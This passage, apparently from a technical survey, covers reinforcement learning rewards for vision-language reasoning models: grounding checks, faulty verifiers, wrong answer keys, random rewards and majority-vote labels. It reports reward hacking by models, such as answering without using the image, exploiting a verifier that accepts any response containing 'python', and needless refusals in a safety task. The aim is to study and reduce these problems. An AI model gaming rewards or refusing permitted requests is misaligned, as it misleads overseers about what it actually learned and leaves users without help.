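Ye and colleagues changed the questions, but other researchers keep ordinary ones with reference answers and add a second signal to the reward. This signal may depend on whether the model can answer from its own description of the picture, whether its response changes when the picture does, or whether its reasoning supports its answer. Reward hacking means raising the reward without doing the task better. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists guessing from language without using the image as a main form of it in multimodal models. A second signal helps only if the model can't raise it by another shortcut.

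### When more reasoning lowers accuracy

An outcome reward doesn't check whether the model still uses the image late in a long response. In *More Thought, Less Accuracy?*, Tian, Zou and colleagues (2025) cut off the reasoning of three trained models at commas, full stops and line breaks, and asked for an immediate answer. This compares the same response at different lengths, so question difficulty can't distort the result as it can when counting "aha" phrases. Accuracy rose early in the reasoning and then levelled off. On MMStar and HallusionBench, two tests that rely heavily on perception, accuracy ended more than two points below its peak, which cancelled most of the benefit of reasoning.

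Tian and colleagues had GPT-5 sort the errors of one model, Vision-R1. About 55% were misreadings of the image and 33% were faulty logic. Many of the misreadings counted as avoidable by stopping earlier, because the model had given the right answer at some earlier stopping point. But on yes-or-no questions like those in HallusionBench, a model that keeps changing its answer will often give the right one by luck.

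Their explanation is "visual forgetting". As a response grows, the weight the model gives image tokens when choosing the next word (its attention to the image) falls almost to zero. *Remember-R1* (2026) reports a similar decline both before and after its own training. Some decline is unsurprising, since attention is spread over more and more text. Better evidence for the explanation is that showing the models the image again at four points in the response raised average accuracy about 1.5 points above ordinary reasoning.

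The training method that Tian and colleagues propose, VAPO, tests the model's perception partway through. GPT-5 writes true and false claims about each training image, and the model judges one claim at each of 20 random points in its reasoning. The reward is

$$R=R_{\text{answer}}+R_{\text{format}}+0.1\,\mathbb{1}[\text{answer correct}]\,R_{\text{perception}}.$$

Here $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise, and $R_{\text{perception}}$ is the weighted share of claims judged correctly. Later claims count more, so the last 30% of a response carries nearly half the weight. The condition on the answer guards against reward hacking, because a model could otherwise score well on perception by writing almost no reasoning.

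Average accuracy rose as the number of checks increased from zero, which is plain GRPO, and levelled off near 20. The seven-billion-parameter model averaged 51.1 on six mathematical tests and 63.1 on four general ones. These averages are 2.0 and 3.2 points above Vision-R1's, though a different team trained that model. The method also needs claims from GPT-5 and 20 short judgments per response. A correct judgment shows that the model can still read the image at that point, but not that its reasoning uses what it reads.

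### Answering from a description

Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Rewarding Vision-Language Model via Reasoning Decomposition*, check the model's reading of the image through what it writes down. In their method, Vision-SR1, the model writes a description of the image, then its reasoning, then an answer $a$. The same model then receives the question and the description without the image, and produces a second answer $\hat a$. With $a^*$ for the reference answer, the reward is

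$$r=\mathbb{1}[a=a^*]+\mathbb{1}[\hat a=a^*]+\alpha\,r_{\text{format}}.$$

This needs no outside judge, but it requires a second round of generation for every response, and both main terms need the reference answer.

After the same cold start and on the same 47,000 questions, the seven-billion-parameter model averaged 58.8 over eight tests, compared with 57.4 for GRPO with the answer reward alone. The three-billion-parameter model averaged 52.9, compared with 50.6. Some of this gain comes from asking for a description. When Li and colleagues kept the three-part format but dropped the second reward, the larger model averaged 57.7 and the smaller one 51.5, so the second reward added only 1.1 and 1.4 points.

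A model could game this reward. On the triangle problem, a description that leaves out the equal sides would still earn a full point, because the second pass could reach 25.9 by the same shortcut as before. A description that just states the answer would earn a full point too.

Li and colleagues measured such shortcuts by counting correct answers whose descriptions were not enough for another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to reach the answer. At seven billion parameters, the second reward lowered their share from 7.9% to 6.7%. All of that drop comes from MathVerse, where the share fell from 15.5% to 4.7%; it rose on four of the other seven tests. At three billion parameters, the reported average fell from 7.6% to 5.6%, but the shares for the individual tests average about 5.7% with or without the second reward. These results are weak evidence that the reward reduces shortcuts in general.

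### Comparing intact and altered images

A description is unnecessary if the training can measure directly how much a response depends on the image. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning*, do this with a method called PAPO. After the model writes a response $o$, they hide a large part of the image, for example 60% of its patches, and compute how likely the same response would have been:

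$$r_{\text{mask}}=\frac{\pi_\theta(o\mid v,x)}{\pi_\theta(o\mid v_{\text{mask}},x)}.$$

They then add $\gamma\,(r_{\text{mask}}-\log r_{\text{mask}}-1)$ to the GRPO objective, where $\gamma$ is a small weight. This term has the same form as GRPO's penalty for drifting from the starting model, but with the opposite sign, so training pushes the two probabilities apart. The expression in brackets is zero if the mask makes no difference, 0.31 if the response is twice as likely with the intact image, and 6.7 if it is ten times as likely.

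Because the term has no upper limit, Wang and colleagues warn that a model may "hack" it until performance collapses. The warning sign is rising entropy with both the intact and the masked image, so they penalize both entropies. Penalizing entropy doesn't make the term check correctness, so a response that confidently misreads a label can still depend on the image as strongly as one that reads it properly.

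With PAPO, the seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL averaged 61.66, up from 58.78 with GRPO, and the three-billion-parameter model averaged 49.92, up from 47.92. The paper's headline gains of 4.4% to 17.5% are relative, not percentage points. More than half of the larger model's gain comes from one counting test, where accuracy rose from 73.94 to 89.81. The other eight scores rose by 1.3 points on average. The method requires an extra pass over each finished response but no outside model.

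In "Thinking with Deltas", Gao and colleagues add a third version of the image, blurred with noise. They train the model to keep its predictions for the intact image far from those for the masked image and close to those for the noisy one. Across ten general and medical tests, the seven-billion-parameter model averaged 69.7, compared with 65.4 for GRPO and 67.2 for PAPO. It averaged 68.1 with the masking term alone and 67.0 with the noise term alone.

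The gain over GRPO is probably somewhat inflated, because Gao and colleagues chose to hide 60% of the image for mathematics and 20% for medicine after comparing scores on these same tests. Hiding less of a medical image does make sense, since heavy masking can cover a small lesion entirely. A model could also satisfy both terms by learning to recognize the mask and writing something different whenever it appears.

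Their most striking result comes from a model trained without either term. It averaged 55.8% with images and 56.3% on text alone, as though the images slightly hurt its performance. The model was trained with DAPO, a variant of GRPO that drops the drift penalty and replaces groups whose answers are all right or all wrong. Five of its six scores with images match, to the first decimal, those of a DAPO run that collapsed late in training, reported in the PAPO paper. The result may well come from a damaged model, so it is weak evidence about reinforcement learning in general. The comparison also omits the most useful test, which is how much the model trained with the new objective drops without images.

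### Reasoning that supports its answer

A model can read an image correctly and still write reasoning that contradicts its answer. In *Prioritizing the Best*, Jia, Zhang and Jiang (2026) give an example in which the reasoning derives −11, the boxed answer is 10, and the verifier marks the answer correct. They used a judge model to look for such contradictions in answers to 2,500 questions from five tests. "Reliable accuracy" below (their "reliability-conditioned accuracy") is ordinary accuracy minus the share of answers that are correct but inconsistent with their reasoning. All figures are percentages.

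| Training of Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Accuracy | Correct but inconsistent | Reliable accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.0 | 1.7 | 47.3 |
| Answer reward only | 53.6 | 6.2 | 47.4 |
| Plus a model scoring each step | 49.1 | 2.3 | 46.8 |
| Plus a judge scoring each response | 53.8 | 1.5 | 52.3 |
| Plus a judge ranking correct responses | 55.9 | 1.2 | 54.7 |

With the answer reward alone, accuracy rose by 4.6 points, but nearly all of the gain was in answers that the reasoning didn't support.

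The last row is the groupwise ranking reward. A language model, gpt-oss-20b, reads all the correct responses to a question together and ranks them, with ties allowed. If $K$ responses are correct, response $i$ beats $b_i$ of them and ties with $c_i$, its reward is

$$R_i=1+\frac{b_i+\tfrac12 c_i}{K-1}-\frac12.$$

Wrong responses still get 0. Suppose four of eight responses are correct, and the judge ranks A first, B and C tied, and D last. Their rewards are 1.5, 1, 1 and 0.5, and the group's average is 0.5. GRPO then gives A an advantage of +1.79, B and C +0.89, and D 0. With six correct responses, the average rises to 0.75, and a correct response ranked last without a tie gets a negative advantage. The ranking also produces a signal when all eight answers are correct, which the answer reward alone does not.

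Scoring each response separately takes up to eight calls to the judge per question, while ranking them all takes one. Ranking also gives more consistent rewards. When Jia and colleagues repeated the judging four times on the same responses, the variance of the rewards was 0.016 with ranking and 0.026 with separate scores.

Reliable accuracy rose from 47.4% to 54.7%, with 2.3 points coming from higher accuracy and 5.0 from fewer contradictions. On open-ended questions, accuracy was 44.71% with or without the ranking. The baseline also seems to vary between runs, since another answer-only run on the same data ended at 49.9%.

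The judge receives the reference answer but not the image, so it can't check claims about the diagram. A model could learn to write a coherent argument based on an invented measurement. The judge that measures inconsistency also makes mistakes, for example when the answer options appear only in the image and it can't match a letter to its content.

Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *PaLMR*, give the judge information about the picture. Gemini lists the objects, attributes and spatial relations in each training image. A text-only Qwen3 model then compares the new response with a stored reference response and decides which is more faithful to those facts. The reward is

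$$R=S\,(0.9\,R_{\text{answer}}+0.1\,R_{\text{format}}),$$

where $S$ is 1 if the new response wins and 0 otherwise. A correct answer with unfaithful reasoning therefore earns nothing.

Trained on 4,728 questions, PaLMR scored 70.9 on HallusionBench, compared with 66.7 for GRPO. Scores on three other tests rose by between 1.1 and 1.6 points, while MathVista fell from 74.1 to 73.8. The method requires descriptions from Gemini and a comparison by the judge for each response. The judge agreed with people on about 88% of 100 sampled responses. Oddly, a faithful response that only equals a faithful reference doesn't win under the reward rule, so it may earn nothing. The model must also agree with any mistakes in Gemini's descriptions, because the method treats them as fact.

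### What a weak second check can do

In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether rewarding visual evidence can backfire. They trained Qwen3-VL models to answer harmless questions about images and refuse dangerous ones. The simplest reward scored only the choice to answer or refuse. A second version added points for using words from a reference response. A third added points for mentioning things on a list of the image's contents, and a penalty for words found in neither that list nor the reference response. The table gives the percentage of responses that a larger model judged to be reward hacking, such as needless refusals.

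| Reward | 2B | 4B | 8B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer or refuse | 42.6 | 33.2 | 19.1 | 18.3 |
| Plus reference words | 25.5 | 16.6 | 14.5 | 11.9 |
| Plus words for things in the image | 27.7 | 20.0 | 17.2 | 14.1 |

The visual check made hacking more common at every size, though the differences are small (2.2 points is seven responses out of 320). The check matched words against a list of about 19 items per image, so a response could earn points by naming objects without using them.

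On questions about charts, Yao and colleagues replaced the word list with a judge that could see the image, and hacking fell from 10.0% to 8.5%. They conclude that whether visual evidence helps depends on how reliable the check is. That is plausible, but the experiment changed both the task and the check. The same model was also the judge in both training and the final evaluation, so the trained model may partly have learned to give answers that this judge scores highly.

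(They call the simplest reward "outcome-only", but it never compares an answer with a reference answer. It also paid 2 points for refusing a borderline question and 0.5 for answering it, so the high rates in the first row don't apply to ordinary GRPO on mathematics.)

The added signals seem to partly fix the fault. Contradictions became much rarer with the ranking reward, and PaLMR's gain on HallusionBench is hard to explain by tidier writing alone. But a sufficient description, sensitivity to a mask and a judge's approval are all proxies for reading the image. Higher average scores don't prove that the model reads images better, because blind training raises them too. Ye and colleagues' paired pictures would be a stricter test.

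All of these methods still need reference answers. Vision-SR1 uses the reference answer twice, and the ranking reward uses it to decide which responses the judge compares. VAPO and PaLMR get facts about the image from another model, but their main reward still depends on the reference answer. Only the masking and noise terms can be computed without one, and on their own they would reward a model for depending on the image even when the model misreads it.

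## Where correct answers come from, and what wrong ones do

For school mathematics, most reference answers come from people who wrote them for students. The textbook and examination problems in MMK12, for example, came with answers and worked solutions, so the hardest work, writing problems with one right answer and solving them, was already done. Meng and colleagues translated everything from Chinese into English with a language model's help and checked that Math-Verify could read the answers. The resulting fill-in-the-blank training set has 455 elementary school problems, 9,776 middle school problems and 5,385 high school problems.

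For most other pictures, someone has to make the label, but a program can still check the response if the label has a suitable form. The last three rows below are tasks that Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025) used in *From Exploration to Exploitation*.

| Task | Reference answer | The response is correct if |
|---|---|---|
| Solving a geometry problem | A number or expression | It is mathematically equal |
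| Naming a pet's breed | The breed | The names match |
| Finding a button on a screen | A box around the button | The chosen point is inside the box |
| Detecting an object in a photo | A box around the object | The two boxes overlap enough |

A person can draw such a box quickly, but drawing thousands takes a lot of work. *Think, Look, and Revise* (2026) instead uses boxes that Google's Gemini drew. In a manual check of 1,000 examples, about 2% had noticeable errors.

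Other requests have no single correct answer. Two good descriptions of the same photograph may share few words, and so may two good explanations of why a cartoon is funny, so a program can't check such a response by comparing it with one reference.

### A wrong answer key or a faulty verifier

The reward for the triangle problem can be wrong in two ways. The answer key might contain 18.8, the result of mistakenly using the cosine. Or the key might correctly contain 25.9, but the verifier rejects "25.9 units". Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, call these annotation errors and verifier errors. They consider verifier errors mostly fixable, while large numbers of annotation errors remain a problem.

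Either fault can cause a false positive, where a wrong response earns the reward, or a false negative, where a correct response doesn't. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) collects measurements of both from 58 studies. On MATH-500, a set of 500 text-only competition problems, a rule-based verifier rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language model used as the verifier rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones.

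The settings of a rule-based verifier can greatly affect how many correct answers it accepts. In one audit, four configurations of common mathematics verifiers checked the same rewritten answers, all equivalent to the reference, and accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of them. The audit also found that one verifier accepted answers that were off by one whenever the reference was 10,000 or more.

### How random errors weaken the signal

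Suppose first that errors are random, so the verifier's chance of a mistake depends only on whether the response is correct. Let $a$ be the false positive rate and $b$ the false negative rate. A correct response then earns $1-b$ on average, and a wrong one earns $a$. The difference is

$$J = 1 - a - b.$$

If the model answers correctly with probability $p$, the average reward in a large group is $p(1-b)+(1-p)a = a + pJ$. GRPO subtracts this average, which leaves

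$$\text{correct: } (1-p)\,J, \qquad \text{wrong: } -p\,J.$$

With a perfect verifier, the values would be $1-p$ and $-p$, so random errors multiply both by $J$. With 10% false positives and 20% false negatives, $J$ is 0.7. For a question the model gets right half the time, the average values shrink from ±0.5 to ±0.35.

GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, so how much reward errors shrink the gap between the average advantages of correct and wrong responses depends on the success rate. At a 50% success rate, the gap falls from 2.0 to 1.4 (30%). At a 10% success rate, it falls from 3.3 to 1.9 (44%), and more than half of the rewarded responses are wrong because wrong responses are so common. Training still moves in the right direction because each correct response is eight times as likely to be rewarded as each wrong one.

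At $J=0$, correct and wrong responses receive the same average reward, so the reward contains no information about correctness. This happens when the verifier flips a coin or accepts everything. When $J$ is negative, wrong responses receive more reward on average, so training favours them. For example, a verifier that makes both kinds of error 60% of the time has a $J$ of −0.2.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, work out what happens over a whole training run. If $w$ is the model's probability of answering a question wrongly, $\eta$ the learning rate and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the rewards, their simplified model gives

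$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,w^2(1-w)^2.$$

Everything on the right except $J$ is positive, so the sign of $J$ determines whether $w$ rises or falls. As long as $J$ is above zero, $w$ eventually falls to zero, however noisy the verifier is. Random errors then change the rate of learning but not its outcome, which the title calls its "fate".

Rad and colleagues tested this by randomly flipping test results while training a three-billion-parameter Qwen model to write Python. Accuracy on new problems rose when $J$ was positive and fell when it was negative. But training stops after a finite time, so the speed of learning also matters. Gupta and Joshi report that the model reached 20.8 with clean rewards. At $J=0.3$, it reached 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives.

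The formula gives a possible reason for that last difference. When a model is usually wrong, false positives add many stray rewards, which increases $\sigma$ and slows learning. False negatives affect only the few correct responses. (A penalty for drifting from the starting model can also stop training before it reaches the clean result, so more training wouldn't necessarily close the gap.)

Some models tolerate a lot of random error. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 72.0% on MATH-500 with the rewards inverted on 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. With 50% inverted, where $J$ is zero, it didn't learn. But an eight-billion-parameter Llama model collapsed at 30%, where $J$ is still 0.4. The formula predicts only slower learning there, so it leaves out something important about the model.

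### Rewarding the same mistake every time

A wrong answer key reinforces the same mistake each time the question comes up in training. Suppose the key for the triangle is 18.8, the result of the cosine mistake, and the model's eight responses are five 25.9s, two 18.8s and one 44.0. The two 18.8s get an advantage of +1.73, and the other six responses, including the five correct ones, get −0.58. A verifier with random errors would sometimes reward 18.8 and sometimes 44.0, but would still reward 25.9 most often.

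When a question's answer key is wrong, the false negative rate is 100%, so $J$ is zero minus the share of wrong responses that match the key, which can't be positive. If 10% of the keys are wrong, the average $J$ over the whole set may still be close to 0.9, but the questions with wrong keys push training in the wrong direction.

A wrong key does the most harm when it contains an answer the model is already inclined to give. If the key contains 731, for example, probably none of the eight responses will match it. All the rewards are then zero, so the question is wasted but does no other harm.

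A flaw in the verifier can be even worse, because the model may be able to exploit it on every question. Gupta and Joshi describe a test on arithmetic problems in which the verifier accepted any response containing the word "python". Accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% after clean training. When the flaw worked only half the time, the model didn't learn to exploit it. They conclude from this and similar cases that the kind of error matters more than its rate.

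### Making sure that wrong labels are wrong

Zhu and Kang studied answer keys made from a model's own mistakes. Earlier results had suggested that such keys do little harm. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a text-only mathematics model, on its own wrong answers. Its MATH-500 score rose by 24.1 points, compared with 29.1 points from training on correct answers.

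When Zhu and Kang checked 20 of these supposedly wrong labels, eight were correct. Some problems had several valid answers but only one in the original key. In other cases, the program that compared answers had treated two equal forms as different.

They therefore had GPT-5 Pro list every correct answer to each problem, and used Math-Verify to remove labels that matched one. GPT-5 then looked for equivalent answers that Math-Verify had missed. The researchers checked samples of 100 by hand and revised GPT-5's instructions when they found mistakes. The last sample had none, which puts the error rate below about 3% with 95% confidence. They removed 16.4% of the labels and kept 12,769 problems with wrong answers.

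Training on these labels gave lower scores than training on clean ones, by 9.0 points on MATH-500, 10.0 on problems from the AIME competition, and 8.5 on problems from another competition, the AMC. Shao and colleagues had found a gap of 5.0 points on MATH-500, so the hidden correct labels probably accounted for part of the apparent robustness. The average loss across the tests grew steadily with the share of wrong labels, from 1.5 points with 10% wrong to 9.8 with all of them wrong.

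The model still scored slightly higher than before training, so "destructive" is a strong word for this result. But it did no better than a model rewarded just for putting its answer in a box, so it had probably learned little mathematics. When allowed several attempts at each problem, it solved fewer than the untrained model, while the model trained on correct labels solved more. That last result goes against Yue and colleagues' finding that longer training reduces the range of problems a model can solve.

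During training, the average reward was about two and a half times as high with the wrong labels as with the correct ones, because the wrong labels were answers the model had given before and could easily reproduce. Someone watching only the reward would have thought that training was going better than usual.

Using random integers between 1 and 1,000 as the answers gave the worst results, leaving the model 6.7 to 27.8 points below its starting scores. This is surprising, because random answers should rarely match the model's responses. One possible explanation is that a rare match has a large effect. If one response in a group of 16 matches, its advantage is +3.87, and nearly all of the update then comes from a few lucky guesses.

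Changing the algorithm didn't help much. Zhu and Kang tried five variants of GRPO with half the labels wrong, and all of them scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below ordinary GRPO trained on clean labels. One variant corrects the rewards for known error rates, but it failed even when they gave it the true rates. It assumes that errors are independent of the question, which is false when the errors come from a wrong answer key.

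Human mistakes in the training data led to similar losses. One researcher corrected 600 examples from BIRD, a text-only set that asks for database queries, and another checked each correction. They found errors in 372 examples (62%). Training five models on the original examples instead of the corrected ones lowered their accuracy by 5.7 to 12.1 points.

### Do the studies contradict each other?

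*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) found wrong rewards much less harmful than Zhu and Kang did. Its best result stayed within two points of clean training even when the rewards of up to 15% of groups were inverted. Gupta and Joshi attribute the disagreement to the kind of error, since the inverted rewards were wrong at random, whereas Zhu and Kang's labels repeated the model's own mistakes.

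This is probably right, but it can't be the whole explanation. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes replacing correct answers with the model's most frequent wrong answer, which should be the harmful kind of error. With up to 30% of answers replaced, most results stayed close to those from training on correct answers. Qwen models tolerated up to 70% on mathematics and science, but Llama models got worse at 50%, as did Qwen models on graph problems.

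Training may tolerate some wrong labels because the remaining labels are correct. A wrong answer key for one triangle problem can reward using the cosine where the sine is needed, but correct keys for other triangles still reward the sine. A model can benefit from this only if it learns general methods instead of memorizing individual answers. The Llama results fit this explanation, since on mathematics Llama's training reward rose almost equally fast whether its labels were right or wrong.

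### Why random rewards raised some scores

Shao and colleagues also gave rewards that had nothing to do with the answer. Qwen2.5-Math-7B started at 49.4% on MATH-500.

| Reward for Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| Correct answer | 29.1 |
| Model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| Wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Coin flip | 21.4 |
| Answer in a box | 13.8 |

A coin flip has $J=0$, so the formula predicts no systematic improvement. Results also depend heavily on the model. Rewarding wrong answers helped the general-purpose Qwen2.5 models too, but for Llama and OLMo models, rewards unrelated to correctness mostly made no difference or lowered the score. On the 2025 AIME problems, which were released after the models' training data was collected, every reward other than the correct answer changed Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

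A habit from pretraining partly explains why random rewards raise scores. Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its solutions, although it couldn't run the code, and those solutions were correct much more often than the rest. After training with random rewards, the share with code rose above 90%. Making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score by 15 points without training. Most of the gain from random rewards could therefore come from using an existing skill more often.

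It is less clear why a coin flip would encourage that habit. Shao and colleagues point to clipping. With a limit of 20%, a token at 50% probability can rise by 10 percentage points before clipping takes effect, while a token at 1% can rise by only 0.2 points. This could favour what the model already does most often. When they removed clipping, scores rose in some runs and fell in others, apparently by chance.

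Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, calculate that this effect is too small to teach the model anything useful. They report gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models as well. Their explanation is that a strong model produces few wrong responses that could be rewarded by chance, so random rewards do it less harm.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) instead attributes these gains to test problems that were already in the pretraining data. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of them, and a Llama model completed 3.8%. On new problems, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) identifies layers of the network that seem to switch the model from reasoning to recalling answers.

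Memorized problems can't explain the newest results, because Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) used newly generated arithmetic problems in *Probe with Participation Trophies*. They trained two versions of an OLMo model, saved at different points in its pretraining, on the same responses with the same random rewards. The later version, which had seen more task-focused data, went from 13.5% to 80.0% in its best run, while the earlier one never finished above 9.5%.

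The 80% is misleading, however, because it is the best of 16 runs. With random rewards, the average gain for the later version was only 4.5 points, though a few runs happened to bring out a skill the model already had. Picking the best run requires testing all 16 against correct answers, so the method still needs an answer key.

Random rewards are still not a practical substitute for labels. In the 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues write that such gains "do not reflect genuine capability improvements" and advise testing new rewards on several model families.

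### Wrong labels for images

Nearly all of this evidence comes from text, but Xu and colleagues ran similar experiments with images. They trained the three-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL to find elements on 500 screenshots and, separately, to name pet breeds from four photographs of each. A wrong label was a box of the same size elsewhere on the screen for the screenshots, and another breed chosen at random for the pets. The table gives percentage accuracy after ordinary GRPO.

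| Wrong labels | Screen elements | Pet breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 70.6 | 59.2 |
| 0% | 82.2 | 70.7 |
| 20% | 81.8 | 68.8 |
| 50% | 76.2 | 68.5 |
| 80% | 72.0 | 64.7 |
| 100% | 71.0 | 54.7 |

The model kept almost all of its gain on screenshots when a fifth of the labels were wrong. When half were wrong, it kept about 48% of the gain on screenshots and 81% on pets. Three other models, including one from the InternVL family, kept between 45% and 63% of their gains on screenshots at the same error rate.

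Xu and colleagues suggest that many wrong labels automatically have no effect under GRPO. If every response points to the real button and the label is somewhere else, all the rewards are zero and the model doesn't change. This works well when the wrong box is in an odd place, but it should work less well for pets, because a randomly chosen breed may resemble the right one and the model may sometimes guess it. That would explain why entirely wrong labels did no harm on screenshots but lowered the score on pets by 4.5 points. The results also don't show the large gains that Shao and colleagues saw with wrong answers.

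In these runs, wrong labels replaced correct ones, so some of the loss may come from having fewer correct labels. Another experiment kept all 500 correctly labeled screenshots and added mislabeled ones. Accuracy fell from 82.2% to 79.4% with 50 added and to 78.0% with 250. The test had only 500 questions, so the first drop is a difference of 14 answers, but every run with added wrong labels scored below the run without them.

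Xu and colleagues' remedy encourages varied responses for most of training and confident ones at the end. With half the labels wrong, it raised the screenshot score from 76.2% to 80.2%. The same method lowered the score of the two-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL from 32.8% to 25.2%.

These wrong labels were all random, which makes them relatively easy to ignore. But if a model often mistakes one breed for another and also supplies the labels, its wrong answers will keep matching those labels.

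## Using the majority answer in place of the correct one

Several training methods use the model's own answers as labels. They build on majority voting, a common technique that asks a language model the same question many times and takes the most frequent answer. Majority voting made DeepSeek-R1-Zero more accurate on competition problems. If the majority answer is usually better than a single answer, it might also work as a training target.

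The change to GRPO is small. The model samples a group of responses to an unlabelled question. A program extracts their final answers $a_1,\dots,a_G$ and takes the most common one, $\hat a$, as the pseudo-label. Response $i$ then earns

$$r_i=\mathbb{1}[a_i=\hat a],$$

and the advantages, the clipping and the drift penalty work as before.

Suppose three of five responses to a counting question say "2", two say "1", and the correct answer is 1. Rewarding agreement with the majority gives the three wrong responses a reward of 1 and the two right ones a reward of 0. The mean reward is 0.6 and the standard deviation is 0.49, so the wrong responses get an advantage of +0.82 and the right ones get −1.22. With an answer key, the right responses would get +1.22 and the wrong ones −0.82. Using the majority answer therefore reverses the sign of every advantage, and training pushes the model away from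 the correct answer, which it gave in 40% of its responses.

Real votes can be even closer. *VisConf* (2026), which is about choosing among finished responses, includes a question about how much of a photograph two people on a bench take up. Of 32 responses from the three-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL, 16 chose "more than 50%", 15 chose the correct "less than 30%", and one chose another option. Many of the wrong responses reasoned that the people must fill most of the picture because they were its subject. If these 32 responses were a training group, all 15 correct ones would get an advantage of −1.

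### The idea in text: TTRL

*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied this reward to text-only models. Its method, test-time reinforcement learning, trains the model on the test questions themselves, without their answers. The model writes 64 responses to each question for the vote and trains on 32 of them. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on the 2024 AIME problems and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500. After training, its single responses were more accurate than the untrained model's majority answers, which is possible because the program takes new votes as the model improves.

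Part of the gain probably has little to do with the votes. Shao and colleagues got large gains on MATH-500 from the same model by assigning rewards at random. The smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B may also have gained partly by finishing more of its answers within the 3,072-token limit, since its average length on the easiest MATH-500 problems fell from 2,339 tokens before training to 624 after. Llama models are a better test because random rewards mostly didn't help them, and Llama-3.1-8B still rose from 48.6% to 63.7% on MATH-500 with majority-vote rewards.

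At the start of training on AIME, the majority answer was correct for only 37% of the problems, yet 92% of the individual rewards matched those an answer key would have given. A wrong majority answer can still produce correct rewards, which Zuo and colleagues call a "lucky hit". Suppose the correct answer is 7 and the answers in eight responses are 3, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8, 9 and 10. The majority answer, 3, is wrong, but the six responses with other answers still correctly get a reward of 0.

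I find the 92% less reassuring than it sounds. In this example, an answer key would give all eight responses a reward of 0, and the model would not change. The vote gives +1.73 to the two responses of 3 and −0.58 to the other six, so the model learns to answer 3 even though six of the eight rewards were correct. Scattered errors help mainly by letting a correct answer win with few votes. On AIME, the untrained model's most common answer accounted for only 16.6% of its responses.

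### MM-UPT

In *Unsupervised Post-Training for Multi-Modal LLM Reasoning via GRPO*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2025) used the same reward for questions with images and called the method MM-UPT. They hid the answers in three existing training sets and trained the seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL on each. Before training, the model averaged 49.47 across MathVision, MathVerse, MathVista and WeMath.

| Training questions | With true answers | With votes |
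|---|---|---|
| Geometry3K | 53.22 | 51.23 |
| GeoQA | 51.65 | 51.97 |
| MMR1 | 53.17 | 53.17 |

GeoQA has about 8,000 fill-in-the-blank geometry questions, and this MMR1 set has 7,000 questions on charts and geometry. Training on MMR1 with correct answers and with majority answers gave exactly the same average score, but only by coincidence, since results differed on individual benchmarks. Correct answers raised the MathVision score by 4.1 points and majority answers raised it by 1.3, while majority answers did 1.5 points better on both MathVista and WeMath.

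Reinforcement learning on the majority answers worked much better than supervised training on the responses that agreed with them. When Wei and colleagues used supervised training, the MMR1 average reached only 49.97. Models that had already been trained on correct answers gained less from voting. For example, MM-Eureka's seven-billion-parameter model went from 53.10 to 53.78 on Geometry3K.

The researchers also let the model write its own questions, either from an image with its original question and answer or from the image alone. Training on the majority answers to the image-only questions gave averages of 52.32, 52.67 and 52.16 for images from Geometry3K, GeoQA and MMR1. The first two averages are higher than those from training with the original questions. Some of the model's questions mentioned things that weren't in the picture, so they may not have had a correct answer, but the model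 still improved.

Voting failed on ThinkLite-11K, a set chosen to contain questions the model rarely gets right. Scores fell on all four tests, including MathVista from 66.3 to 59.2, and the average fell from 49.47 to 44.11. Wei and colleagues therefore recommend training on labelled data first, then using votes to refine the model.

### Similar scores from less accurate labels

The MMR1 tie does not show that the votes were about as accurate as the answer key. Blind training gave a model of this size most of the normal gain on the same four tests, so models can score similarly even when their training data differ greatly.

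GRPO also keeps some wrong majority answers from doing direct harm, because every advantage is zero when the model misreads a diagram so consistently that all its responses agree. The harm comes from questions where a wrong answer gets the most votes and the correct one comes second. The model could have learned from a true label on these same questions.

A later comparison is less favourable to voting. In *When Models Judge Themselves*, Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained the same model on the same three sources. Its average score on five tests was 34.6 before training.

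| Training questions | With true answers | With votes |
|---|---|---|
| Geometry3K | 37.7 | 35.4 |
| GeoQA | 37.5 | 36.0 |
| MMR1 | 37.7 | 36.1 |

Here, training on majority answers produced between about a quarter and a half of the gain from training on correct answers. Wu and colleagues were proposing a rival method, so they had little reason to tune the voting carefully, but the gap appears on all three sets. Voting also lowered MathVision scores from 53.0 to 51.7 for Qwen3-VL-8B and from 12.8 to 9.6 for Qwen2-VL-2B, so neither a stronger nor a weaker starting model guarantees a gain.

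On MMVP, a non-mathematical test of visual reasoning, the model's score fell from 77.2 to 74.6 after training on majority answers to MMR1 questions. There is no comparable result for training on the correct answers, so the choice of questions may have contributed as much to the drop as the use of majority answers.

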